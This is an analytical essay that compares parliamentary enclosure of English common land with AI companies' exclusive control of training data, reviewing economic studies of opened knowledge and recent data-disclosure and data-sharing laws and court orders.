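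Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, 3,828 of them from 1750 to 1819, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* puts the area they enclosed at 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. The acreage must be a later estimate, because a minister told the House of Commons in 1911 that his department had no record of land enclosed before 1845 (Hansard, 1911). The figure also excludes land that owners enclosed without an Act.

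### What happened to harvests and landholding

The effects of enclosure are hard to measure because parishes chose whether to petition Parliament for it. Those that had already consolidated much of their land had less to gain from an Act and may already have had good harvests. Comparing them with parishes that Parliament enclosed would make enclosure look less useful than it was.

Heldring and colleagues got round this problem by using the element of luck in whether an enclosure bill passed. About a fifth of bills failed, often because they broke procedural rules, and the committees that applied those rules consisted mostly of MPs from the area. For each parish, the researchers calculated the success rate of petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes. A high success rate nearby made an Act more likely, but it was unrelated to several earlier signs of local wealth, such as tax payments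 in 1525. The researchers could therefore use it to estimate the effect of enclosure on some 3,600 parishes with farming records from around 1836.

One study found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. It also found that enclosure raised the Gini coefficient for land by 0.22, a very large increase given that the average was 0.74. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone's land is worth the same to 1 when one person has it all.

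The estimated 45 percent rise in yields applies only to parishes where the chance of success in Parliament affected the decision to enclose. Across all parishes, the estimated effect is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or about 10 percent. The 45 percent estimate also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 8 to 82 percent. Other historians' estimates range from 1.9 percent to about 25 percent. Enclosure probably raised yields, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

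Some of the gain from enclosure came from letting farmers try a new crop rotation, such as one with turnips, without the agreement of the neighbours who had shared the open field. The new roads that often came with an enclosure Act also helped. Making text exclusive doesn't bring a comparable gain in independence, because many companies can already train models on the same book in different ways without consulting one another. Someone defending exclusive data therefore needs another argument, such as that exclusivity pays for scanning books that would otherwise go unscanned.

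### From pastures to ideas

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people inevitably ruin what they share. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner £10 and does £15 of damage to a pasture that twenty villagers use. The owner bears only 75 pence of the damage and so adds the cow. If everyone reasons this way, the grass runs out.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, replied to Hardin in 1990 with examples of commons that had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Hardin had described a pasture open to all, but successful commons limit who may use them, and the users enforce the rules.

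Reading an encyclopaedia does not use it up the way grazing uses up pasture, but readers can overload its servers and exhaust its volunteers. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that automated crawlers caused 65 percent of the most expensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation had trouble serving human readers at busy times. Ostrom's advice to set boundaries is therefore useful even for material that anyone may copy.

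The legal scholar James Boyle made the comparison between land and ideas famous. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), he argued that copyrights and patents were spreading over things that had belonged to everyone, including human genes. He recognised that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, which makes the case for enclosing them weaker than it is for land.

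Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, asked in 2002 how volunteers could produce Linux, a free operating system good enough to compete with Microsoft's. He argued that when a product needs many small contributions from people with different skills, a loosely organised group can make it more efficiently than a company can. Volunteers choose the tasks they are good at, and someone checks their work before adding it to the product. Benkler called this commons-based peer production and thought science was its most important example.

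Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that too much ownership can also leave a resource unused, a problem they called an anticommons. A company developing a drug might need permission from the owners of many separately patented gene fragments, and any one owner could block the project. If a project needs 20 licences and each owner agrees 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting all 20 is only about 36 percent.

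Katyal, Morten and Dean, in *The Third Enclosure Movement*, expect something similar from AI. Companies collect material from the public web but keep their own data and methods as trade secrets. Website owners respond with paywalls, stricter terms and blocked crawlers, so that everyone eventually needs many overlapping licences. These barriers also affect people who have never trained a model. Noroozian and colleagues point out that the usual way of blocking crawlers is so crude that it can shut out researchers and web archives too.

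### Williams's argument about science

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), Peter Williams of the Center for Astrophysics argues that AI makes a new enclosure possible. He writes that English enclosure gave common land to the rich and destroyed the way of life that had sustained the commons, and that AI could do both to science.

He starts by noting that many people built the scientific literature, open-source software and Wikipedia, mostly without selling their work. Companies have always been able to profit from pieces of this commons, for instance by making a film about Sherlock Holmes. A language model draws on nearly all of it at once, and no company could ask permission from everyone who has written on the internet. AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people whose work they used have so far received a few billion at most, largely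 from the Anthropic settlement.

Williams then turns to the people who check contributions, such as journal editors, peer reviewers and the programmers who maintain open-source projects. They now face floods of bad submissions because chatbots let anyone produce plausible work in seconds. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with a language model's help. Researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

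A flood of submissions can harm a project even when some of them are good. In an invented example, a volunteer has time to check 20 submissions a week and receives 20, of which 10 are good. The number then rises to 100, of which 12 are good. If the volunteer can't tell which are good without reading them, 20 picked at random will include only two or three good ones. The project receives more good work than before but accepts about a quarter as much. The volunteer also spends most of the time reading bad submissions, and may quit.

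Williams's last argument is that nobody enclosed science earlier because commercial publishers, which have long tried to control the literature, depended on researchers to write it. If machines write much of it, researchers lose the bargaining power that this dependence gave them. Companies have long had a motive to turn shared knowledge into private wealth, and AI now gives them the means. Williams thinks the economic incentives point towards a new enclosure, but that whether one follows is a political question.

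Williams makes a much stronger case that science is under strain than that companies are about to own it. There is good evidence that reviewers are overloaded, but this has little to do with exclusive data. People can produce bad papers with open-weight models, and they would continue to even if every AI company published its corpus. Wikipedia's ban is also the kind of boundary that Ostrom found in commons that survive, so it may be a sign that Wikipedia is adapting. Williams also accepts that AI is making valuable contributions, particularly in mathematics.

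### Does anyone lose the original?

The main objection to calling AI training enclosure is that training doesn't take the material away from anyone. Villagers who lost access to a pasture lost the use of its grass, but when a company trains a model on a scientific paper, everyone who could read the paper before still can. Williams concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched".

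Contracts can stop people from using a text even when the text itself survives. A European library that let Google scan its old books generally can't give the files to a commercial rival of Google until an embargo ends. The rival is excluded, but unlike a villager who lost the use of a common pasture, it never had the files.

Destructive scanning removes a physical copy and creates a digital one, but no one has shown that an AI company has destroyed the last copy of anything.

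A more serious loss may be text that people never write in public. Noroozian and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. Programmers who once posted their questions publicly may now ask a chatbot, and the conversation goes into a company's private records. The old answers remain online, but the commons grows more slowly and the company's collection grows faster. This looks more like enclosure than the copying of old books does, because outsiders lose access to knowledge that people would otherwise have shared.

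### Rights, consent and gains

Rights to common land belonged to particular people. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) examined ten settlements in the Midlands and found that most labourers there had no common pasture rights before enclosure. Enclosing a pasture could therefore take a right from one family and nothing from the family next door. In contrast, everyone has the right to copy public-domain books, but that right doesn't oblige a library to hand over its scans or a company to share the copies it made.

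Consent is complicated in both cases. Under enclosure, large landowners overruled small ones, but they did so in public, and the commissioners had to hear objections. Authors whose books Anthropic scanned had no such hearing beforehand, and a court later decided that Anthropic had not needed their permission. Wikipedia's contributors did agree to let others reuse their work, but most agreed before chatbots existed, and the licence does not let them allow some purposes and forbid others.

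Enclosure produced more wheat, but the land went mostly to people who already had plenty. AI companies may similarly end up with most of the profits from shared text, though their users also benefit. The comparison is weaker on access, because text can be copied and no law stops another company from training on the same web pages, whereas commoners who lost their rights could no longer use the pasture.

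Some critics worry most about the loss of work. In *AI automation is enclosure*, Vipra (2025) argues that AI could take away people's ability to earn a living by thinking. This would be a much greater harm than keeping a few books private, but it depends on how well AI does people's jobs, and could happen even if the training data were open to everyone. The history is also less clear than the comparison suggests. According to the UK Parliament, historians disagree about how far enclosure drove farm labourers permanently into the towns.

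### Can it be undone?

Exclusive access to data is much easier to undo than private ownership of land. Reversing enclosure would mean taking farms from their present owners. A company could publish its scans tomorrow and still have them, although it would lose an advantage over its rivals and might break copyright law. If the data is only under embargo, the restriction ends without anyone having to reverse it.

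Training on a text is harder to undo, because developers can delete a book from a corpus but have no dependable way to remove everything a trained model learned from it.

Compensation is the obvious alternative. In 1797 the political writer Thomas Paine proposed paying everyone for the loss of their natural share in the land, while leaving the farms with their owners. Vipra models a tax on data on this proposal, with the revenue helping to fund a universal basic income. The tax would give people some of the money made from shared knowledge, but it wouldn't give them or a rival company access to any private text.

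### One word for two complaints

Critics use "enclosure" both for taking from the commons and for keeping others out. An essay published by Bot Populi, for example, objects that AI companies use people's work without consent or payment and hide their datasets as trade secrets. An article in ProMarket uses the word only for keeping others out, warning of a "digital enclosure loop" in which a company's exclusive films or programmes attract viewers, and data about those viewers help improve its AI.

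Stricter copyright would address the taking. If developers needed a licence to train on a book, authors could refuse or ask for money. But it could keep more competitors out. HarperCollins's deal set a fee of $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. At that rate, licences for a million books would cost $5 billion, compared with about $15 million for second-hand copies. A few companies could pay $5 billion, but a university could not. No one could license the orphan works at any price. Companies that had already trained on the books might keep what their models had learned, unless the new rule also applied to past training.

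Copyright can also protect a commons, as the licence used for Linux shows. Anyone may use and change the program, but those who distribute a changed version must share it on the same terms. Writers could try to attach a similar condition to training, allowing a company to use their work only if it released the resulting model. But under American law, as applied in *Bartz*, a company that doesn't need permission to train can ignore such a condition. Stricter copyright would make the condition enforceable, but it would help newcomers only if many writers chose openness over payment.

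A law requiring companies to publish their corpora would give competitors text that they can't reach now, but an author who objected to one company's use of a book would then have to put up with everyone else using it too.

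## What happened when knowledge was fenced off or forced open in the past?

English enclosure changed who controlled land, which only one farmer can plough at a time. Economists have studied modern cases in which someone restricted or released knowledge itself, including gene sequences, patents, science books and satellite images. The effects are hard to isolate because a valuable gene or a popular book attracts attention whether or not access is free. A fair test needs similar material for which access did not change at the same time.

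### Celera's hold on human genes

In 1990 a publicly funded consortium, the Human Genome Project, set out to sequence human DNA. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. A company called Celera began a competing effort in 1998 and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. Celera was the only source for 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of those now known, until the public project finished sequencing them by 2003.

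Anyone who agreed not to sell or redistribute Celera's data on these genes could view it online or order a free DVD, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from it had to negotiate a licence. The companies knew the genes would be free within two years, but Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

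In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per publicly sequenced gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

But the public project had started with genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, so more than half of it came from differences between the genes.

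To get around this problem, Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest did not predict which came first. The genes released in 2002 soon had more known links to diseases and other traits, and those released in 2003 did not catch up in the years she studied. Overall, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case genetics as a whole lost less.

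### Bell's patents and Germany's science books

Bell ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. The US government accused it of shutting competitors out of the equipment market, and the two sides settled in 1956. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners. They measured innovation by counting the later patents that cited each one. In a 2017 draft, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that innovation increased by 17 percent and attributed the increase mainly to young and small companies.

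The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. A small company with a free licence to make telephone equipment still had to find a buyer, and Bell, the biggest potential customer, supplied itself. The decree also kept Bell out of most other industries. Newcomers to those industries gained both free patents and the assurance that Bell would not compete with them, so the free patents may not explain the whole increase.

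Because of the war, the US government began in 1942 to let American publishers reprint science books whose copyrights belonged to Germans. The books' prices fell by 25 percent, according to an early draft by Biasi and Moser. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) compares citations to these books with citations to Swiss science books, which the programme did not cover. Their 2018 draft used 334 reprinted books and 1,683 Swiss ones.

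The reprinted books each gained 0.202 English-language citations a year, a rise of 67 percent, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. These figures imply an increase from about 0.3 citations a year to 0.5, or about one extra citation every five years.

The main doubt is that publishers may have chosen to reprint books that American scientists were about to need for war work, and those books would have gained citations anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore compared authors writing in English with authors writing in other languages, who should also have cited the books more if the books were simply becoming more important. Citations rose more among authors writing in English, which supports an effect of the reprints but can't rule out a need specific to America. Better evidence comes from their work on library holdings, which shows that the cheaper books reached more American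 libraries, including poorer ones, and that citations rose most in places that gained access.

### Google's scans and NASA's images

Google's scanning of Harvard's main library made old books easier to find and free to read. Harvard offered only out-of-copyright books, and Google took them shelf by shelf between 2005 and 2009. In one part of the library, Google took 73 percent of the scanned books in a single month. So the date a book went online depended largely on where it was shelved.

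*Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) used these dates to test whether free scans hurt sales of printed copies. It had sales figures for 9,204 books, about a third of which Google scanned. Sales of scanned books rose by 4.8 percent relative to the others. Loans at Harvard fell by about 5 percent, probably because some borrowers read the scan instead.

Sales rose more than 30 percent for little-known books that had sold a few copies before the project, but showed no clear change for bestsellers. Publishers also used the scans to find forgotten books worth reprinting. Each scanned book gained about two extra editions a year, nearly all from independent publishers, and these editions account for about half of the rise in sales.

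The books Google didn't scan were mostly newer and still in copyright, which makes them an imperfect comparison. But Nagaraj and Reimers got almost the same result when they compared scanned books only with each other, using the differences in when Google scanned them. The size of the effect is less certain because most of the books sold no copies in a typical year, and the estimate depends on how one handles those zeros. Another standard method in the same paper gives a rise of about 35 percent, with a wide margin of error, and their 2019 draft also reported about 35 percent.

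They also estimate that a scan costing about $16 brought publishers an extra $3,750. This is probably much too high. The estimate applies a 5 percent rise to average sales of 5,000 copies, but a few bestsellers pull up that average, and scanning did not clearly increase bestsellers' sales.

NASA's Landsat satellite programme, launched in 1972, released information that had not existed before. Its pictures covered huge areas and revealed faults in the Earth's crust, where gold often lies. The satellites were meant to photograph all the land on Earth, but clouds and broken tape recorders left some regions without a usable picture for years. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) compared regions that got their pictures at different times and found that the rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after a region was mapped.

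Nagaraj's 2015 draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divides the land into 9,493 blocks, each 185 kilometres across, and counts 740 discoveries between 1950 and 1990. That is about one discovery per block every 500 years, so the estimate rests on rare events. The timing of the mapping was not entirely accidental, because the programme gave priority to the continental United States. Mining companies may also have moved their drilling from unmapped blocks to mapped ones, in which case total discoveries worldwide would have risen by less than the comparison suggests.

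### Who gained from the opening

Opening up knowledge helped outsiders in all four cases: young companies after the Bell decree, poorer libraries during the war, independent publishers after Google's scans, and small exploration firms after Landsat. The small firms' share of gold discoveries rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent. These cases give some reason to hope that open data would help start-ups compete with the leading AI companies.

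Large firms gained from Landsat too. Nagaraj's draft reports that discoveries by small firms rose 5.8-fold and those by large firms 1.7-fold. If small firms had made one discovery for every nine by large firms, those numbers would have risen to about six and 15. The large firms' share would have fallen, but they would still have made more than half of the additional discoveries. A public corpus could likewise improve leading AI companies' models while helping newcomers more.

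Newcomers also needed more than Landsat's images. Where politics were unstable or regulation uncertain, the images helped large firms but not small ones. Telephone equipment makers had a similar problem in 1956, because access to Bell's patents did not bring them customers. AI start-ups would still need chips and a way to reach users, however much text they could get.

### A lower price or a legal right

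Opening a resource can make it cheaper, give people permission to use it, or do both.

| Case | What happened to the price | What happened to permission |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | Access fees ended | Companies no longer needed a licence for products |
| Bell's patents | Royalties fell to zero | Bell could no longer refuse a licence |
| German science books | Fell by about 25 percent | Publishers could reprint, while readers had never needed permission |
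| Harvard's old books | Free to read online | No change, because copyright had expired |
| Landsat images | $10 to $50 each at launch | No intellectual property restrictions |

The German books are the best evidence on the effect of price. American scientists had always been allowed to read and cite them, and Biasi and Moser found that citations rose more for books whose price fell further. The reprints may also have helped by being in stock, since the war made it hard to order books from Germany. For Bell's patents, price and permission changed together, so nobody can say which mattered more.

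Unclear permission can hold back research even when the data is free to view, as it did with Celera's genes. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the terms allowed her to share the data with her graduate students. Others hoped to turn their research into products and did not know where academic work ended and commercial work began. A company that wanted a licence had to tell Celera its idea, but Celera also developed products, so it might pursue the idea itself.

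AI developers face both obstacles, lack of money and lack of permission, and lowering one does not remove the other. An American university that wants to buy and scan second-hand books mainly lacks money, while a start-up that wants Google's European scans during the embargo mainly lacks permission. A university team that gets the scans for research and later wants to found a company would be in much the same position as the biologists who worried about Celera's terms.

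### The incentive to create the resource

These studies measure what people did with a resource once it existed. They don't show whether anyone would have created it without the prospect of controlling it. Williams stresses this limit in the case of Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera arrived, and many observers credited the competition.

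Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two. That adds up to roughly 2,300 gene-years of restriction, or about one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. If competition from Celera made the average gene public more than a month sooner, it saved more time than the restrictions lost. This rough calculation treats all genes as equally useful, which they are not, but the margin for error is large if Celera really saved anything like two years.

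That would justify rewarding Celera, but not necessarily by letting it restrict the genes. Williams points out that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the genes immediately.

The other cases are even weaker evidence about incentives. The Bell decree covered only existing patents, so Bell could still hope to earn royalties on new ones. German authors could hardly have planned for an American wartime reprint programme, and Harvard's scanned books were written long before Google existed. Taxpayers paid for Landsat, which cost about $125 million at launch. None of these cases shows how a company would behave if it knew in advance that it would have to share what it made.

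Most of the text in an AI corpus also exists already, because people wrote it for other reasons, but exclusivity may encourage companies to scan, clean or commission text. A company that scans old novels gets a better model even if rivals receive the files a few years later, so it would probably still scan many of them. If it had to share the files immediately, it might wait for someone else to pay. The risk is greater for new material. A developer that spends $10 million on problems written by experts might order far fewer if its competitors got them on the same day.

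### How a short wall can leave a lasting mark

By 2008 scientists were publishing about equally often on the Celera genes released in 2002 and those released in 2003, but the 2003 genes still had fewer known links to traits. Scientists had started studying them later and never worked fast enough to catch up.

Suppose researchers find a link for four in every hundred genes each year once the genes are free. Five years after the first release, they have 20 links per hundred genes in the group released first and 16 in the group released a year later. The gap remains four as long as the pace doesn't change. Williams's data are consistent with this pattern, in which scientists lose a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never make it up.

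A fixed delay is less serious than a lead that keeps growing, but it can still do permanent harm to particular projects. A laboratory that chose another gene in 2001 may have trained its students and bought its equipment for that gene, and never gone back. A historian who retires before a library's embargo ends will not write the book that the scans would have made possible.

An AI company with a two-year head start could also collect user records, which rivals would not get even once they had the books. Those records could make its lead grow over time, but the gap between open-weight models and the best commercial ones has been steady, which looks more like a fixed delay, at least for general ability.

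### Where a corpus differs from a gene or a patent

A researcher studying Huntington's disease needs one particular gene, whereas most books in a corpus have substitutes. Restricting a million common books should therefore do less harm per book than Celera's terms did per gene. Restricting books that contain facts recorded nowhere else would be more like restricting genes.

Bell's competitors could read its patents and lacked only the right to use them. AI companies keep their corpora secret, so a legal right to train on a company's scans would be useless without the files. Patents also expire after a fixed time, but a company can keep a corpus secret indefinitely.

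Celera let people view the exact sequence of each gene for free, and research still suffered. Chatbot users get much less than that, which is a reason to doubt that public access to a model makes up for a closed corpus. But someone who learns a fact from a chatbot usually doesn't need a licence to build on it, and that requirement was a large part of the problem with Celera.

The people who benefit may differ too. Thousands of biologists could study a newly released gene, but few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Many more people could search an open corpus on an ordinary computer, so the German books may be a better guide to its effects than Bell's patents. Scholars might gain more from an open corpus than rival AI companies would.

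Nobody has yet measured the effects of opening a large corpus, and a 67 percent rise in citations to wartime reprints can't be used to estimate them. Google's library contracts could provide a test. Under a 15-year embargo, a scan delivered in 2011 becomes free in 2026, while a scan of a similar book delivered in 2014 stays restricted until 2029. If the delivery dates depended on shelf position, as they did at Harvard, economists could compare how scholars and developers use the two sets of scans.

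## Would making companies share their data work?

Lawmakers and judges are already acting, though economists haven't yet measured what an open corpus would be worth. Some lawmakers require AI companies to describe their training data, and the EU and an American judge have ordered Google to share search records with competitors. Other measures have only been proposed, and these would let every developer train on protected works or would make companies hand over the training files themselves.

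A hypothetical case makes these measures easier to compare. A company has bought and scanned a million books. Copyright has expired on 200,000 of them and still covers the rest. A university laboratory wants to train a model on the collection and let historians search the books. It can pay for some computing but not for a million books.

### Describing the data

Disclosure demands the least of a company.

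| Measure | Status | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Covers models released since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 | A summary of the training content, on an official template |
| California's AB 2013 | Took effect in January 2026; xAI is challenging it in court | A high-level summary covering 12 topics |
| US CLEAR Act | A Senate bill from February 2026 | A notice covering every registered copyrighted work |

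Under the EU template, a developer names the large public datasets it used and the web domains that supplied most of its text. It can describe other material in general terms, including books it digitised itself. Developers give the amount of text by ticking a range, and the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. At 100,000 tokens a book, the million scanned books come to about 100 billion tokens, so a company could add or remove the whole collection without ticking a different box.

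California's law covers more topics. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, whether the data include copyrighted works, and when they collected the data. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and xAI's summary is similarly broad, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) notes that the law also applies to those who substantially modify a model, so the laboratory might have to publish its own summary.

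In its lawsuit, xAI argues that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

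OpenAI's summary suggests that California is right, in which case the law does xAI no harm and is nearly useless to its rivals. If xAI is right instead, the summaries would help its competitors a little, which is what people who worry about concentration should want.

The CLEAR Act would reveal much more. Under the bill, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced, developers would have to file their notices with the Copyright Office 30 days before a commercial release, and the office would put them in a public database. Internal use of a model would count as a release, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works*, so the bill would cover some systems that outsiders can't query. Copyright owners could sue for $5,000 per missing notice, up to a total of $2.5 million. A company that left out all 800,000 books would reach that limit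 at the 500th. A court order to stop using the data until it corrected the notice would be a bigger threat to the company.

The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and some old sound recordings. A company would not have to list the 200,000 public-domain books, which the laboratory can copy most freely.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a Californian bill, AB 412, that would also require lists of copyrighted works. Joe Mullin argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) that developers often cannot find out who owns a copyright. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and copyright information on the web is often missing or impossible to verify. He expects the bill to lock in the power of the largest companies. The difficulty of identifying owners is a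 good objection for images and web pages but a poor one for scanned books, because a company that buys books in bulk has invoices and usually ISBNs, so it could produce a list without much trouble.

A full list of titles would be of some use to the laboratory. Buying all 800,000 copyrighted books at $15 each would cost $12 million, but the laboratory could pick the 5,000 most relevant to its subject and buy those for $75,000. It would still have to scan them and find a library willing to lend any that dealers no longer have.

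### Search records for approved rivals

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data, with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search. Fortune (2025) reported that a technical committee would help enforce the remedies, which last six years.

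Google objects that Mehta went too far by including AI companies such as OpenAI. It also argues that it could never recover its trade secrets if it shared the data and then won its appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). That is a fair argument for delay, since competitors can't unlearn what the data taught them. In May 2026 Mehta nevertheless refused to suspend the duty, though he left Google free to ask again, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)).

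More than a year after the order, the case is still on appeal. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government is also appealing because it wants stronger remedies.

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law for very large platforms, has required Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data since March 2024. Google opened a licensing programme the day before the deadline, but almost nobody bought the data. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission replaced Google's terms with its own. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning, which runs to more than 300 pages.

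| | Google's programme | The Commission's terms, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer search |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing, plus a limited return |

Google's programme included a query in the dataset only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries. The remaining queries were mostly of little use, because even a small search engine has its own records of common searches, such as the weather in Paris. Small search engines need data on rare queries, such as a question about an uncommon illness that 20 people have asked, but Google's rule excluded these.

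But rare queries are also the most likely to identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. New York Times reporters soon identified one woman by piecing together details from her searches.

The Commission's rules are meant to prevent this by breaking up each person's history. Google must remove user names, IP addresses and exact times, so that a recipient can't readily tell which queries came from the same person. It must delete very long queries and those with rare terms, such as passwords and street addresses. Each combination of location, device type and language in the data must also apply to at least 1,000 users. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and undergo an independent audit before they receive anything, another within six months, and one every year after that.

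Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said companies would receive private searches "without adequate anonymization of the data and without user knowledge or consent", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The Commission's method should make it much harder to repeat what the reporters did with AOL's data. But it relies partly on recipients keeping their promises, which matters less for a query that 30 people have typed, since it seldom reveals anything about one of them. Europe has accepted somewhat more risk in return for data that rivals can use. Because the rules still delete rare terms, the shared records will remain thinnest for the obscure subjects that outsiders know least about.

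The usefulness of shared data also depends on how fresh it is. Peukert and his colleagues ran a large field experiment on personalised news recommendations, and he reports that the recommendations' effect on clicks vanished after a day and a half without new data on what each user had clicked. News ages unusually fast, whereas a week-old record of which page best explains a tax form is still useful. A record four and a half months old is worth much less for anything in the news.

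Google took the Commission to court on 29 September and asked the judges in Luxembourg to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would benefit from the order, complains that only the recipients face external audits and asks who will check the cost and filtering figures that Google reports about itself (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The price of the data depends on Google's costs, so Google has a reason to report high ones.

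Recipients share the recurring common costs equally, which favours the biggest of them. If these costs came to €20 million a year and four companies took part, each would pay €5 million. That is one cent per user for a company with 500 million users and €100 per user for one with 50,000. The Commission lets Google charge very large recipients an extra margin in some circumstances, but this narrows the difference only a little.

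To take part, a company must average at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also either have offered search there for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have more than €50 million in capital. These conditions keep short-lived, unreliable companies from buying sensitive data, but they also exclude a five-year-old company that added a search engine last year.

For AI, the most important limit is on how recipients may use the data. They can use it to improve their search services, including the search tool that a chatbot uses to find current information. They can't use it to train general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A page about the decision. The measure may therefore help a rival's chatbot find the right page without adding to what its model has learned.

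The laboratory would get nothing under either order, because it has no search engine and the orders don't cover books. Lawmakers could write a similar but much simpler rule for scanned books, since most of the audits and filters exist to protect people's private searches, and a published book reveals nothing private about its buyer.

### Opening YouTube, or closing it to Google

The European Commission is also looking at data that Google does use for training. In December 2025 it opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos. It is examining whether publishers can keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without losing visibility in search. YouTube uploaders have to let Google use their videos, including to train its models, while Google bars competing developers from training on them. Such investigations have no legal deadline and often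 take years.

If the Commission finds that Google broke the law, it could try to restore competition by letting rivals train on YouTube videos too. It could instead let uploaders stay on YouTube while refusing to let Google train on their videos. That would respect uploaders' wishes better, but it would help rivals only if Google lost much of its data.

In *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late*, Radsch (2024) supports using privacy law in a similar way. Regulators could stop a platform from training on its users' posts, or make it so risky that the platform decides against it. She noted that Meta, X and LinkedIn were not training on European users' data at the time. This approach avoids the privacy problem of sharing data, because nobody new receives the posts. But it doesn't affect existing models, so a company that trained on the posts before the ban keeps a benefit that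 newcomers can no longer get.

### Permission for everyone

A law could give all developers the right to train on the same works instead of forcing companies to share their data. Peukert proposes a statutory licence, under which a developer would pay a regulated fee to a public authority or collecting body and could then train on copyrighted web material without negotiating with each owner. A board would set and revise the fees, as the Copyright Royalty Board does for some uses of music in the United States. Large AI companies would pay more than small ones, and the money would reach minor authors as well as big publishers.

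Some voluntary AI licences already exist. Peukert names those from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. He is a member of VG WORT, so he could gain from such schemes. A voluntary licence generally covers only the owners who have joined, which leaves out orphan works. A statutory licence could include them because it doesn't depend on owners' consent.

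India has gone furthest towards a compulsory licence. In December 2025 a committee set up by its commerce ministry proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had obtained lawfully. Owners would not be able to refuse, and developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body once they earned money from their systems. Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that required no payment.

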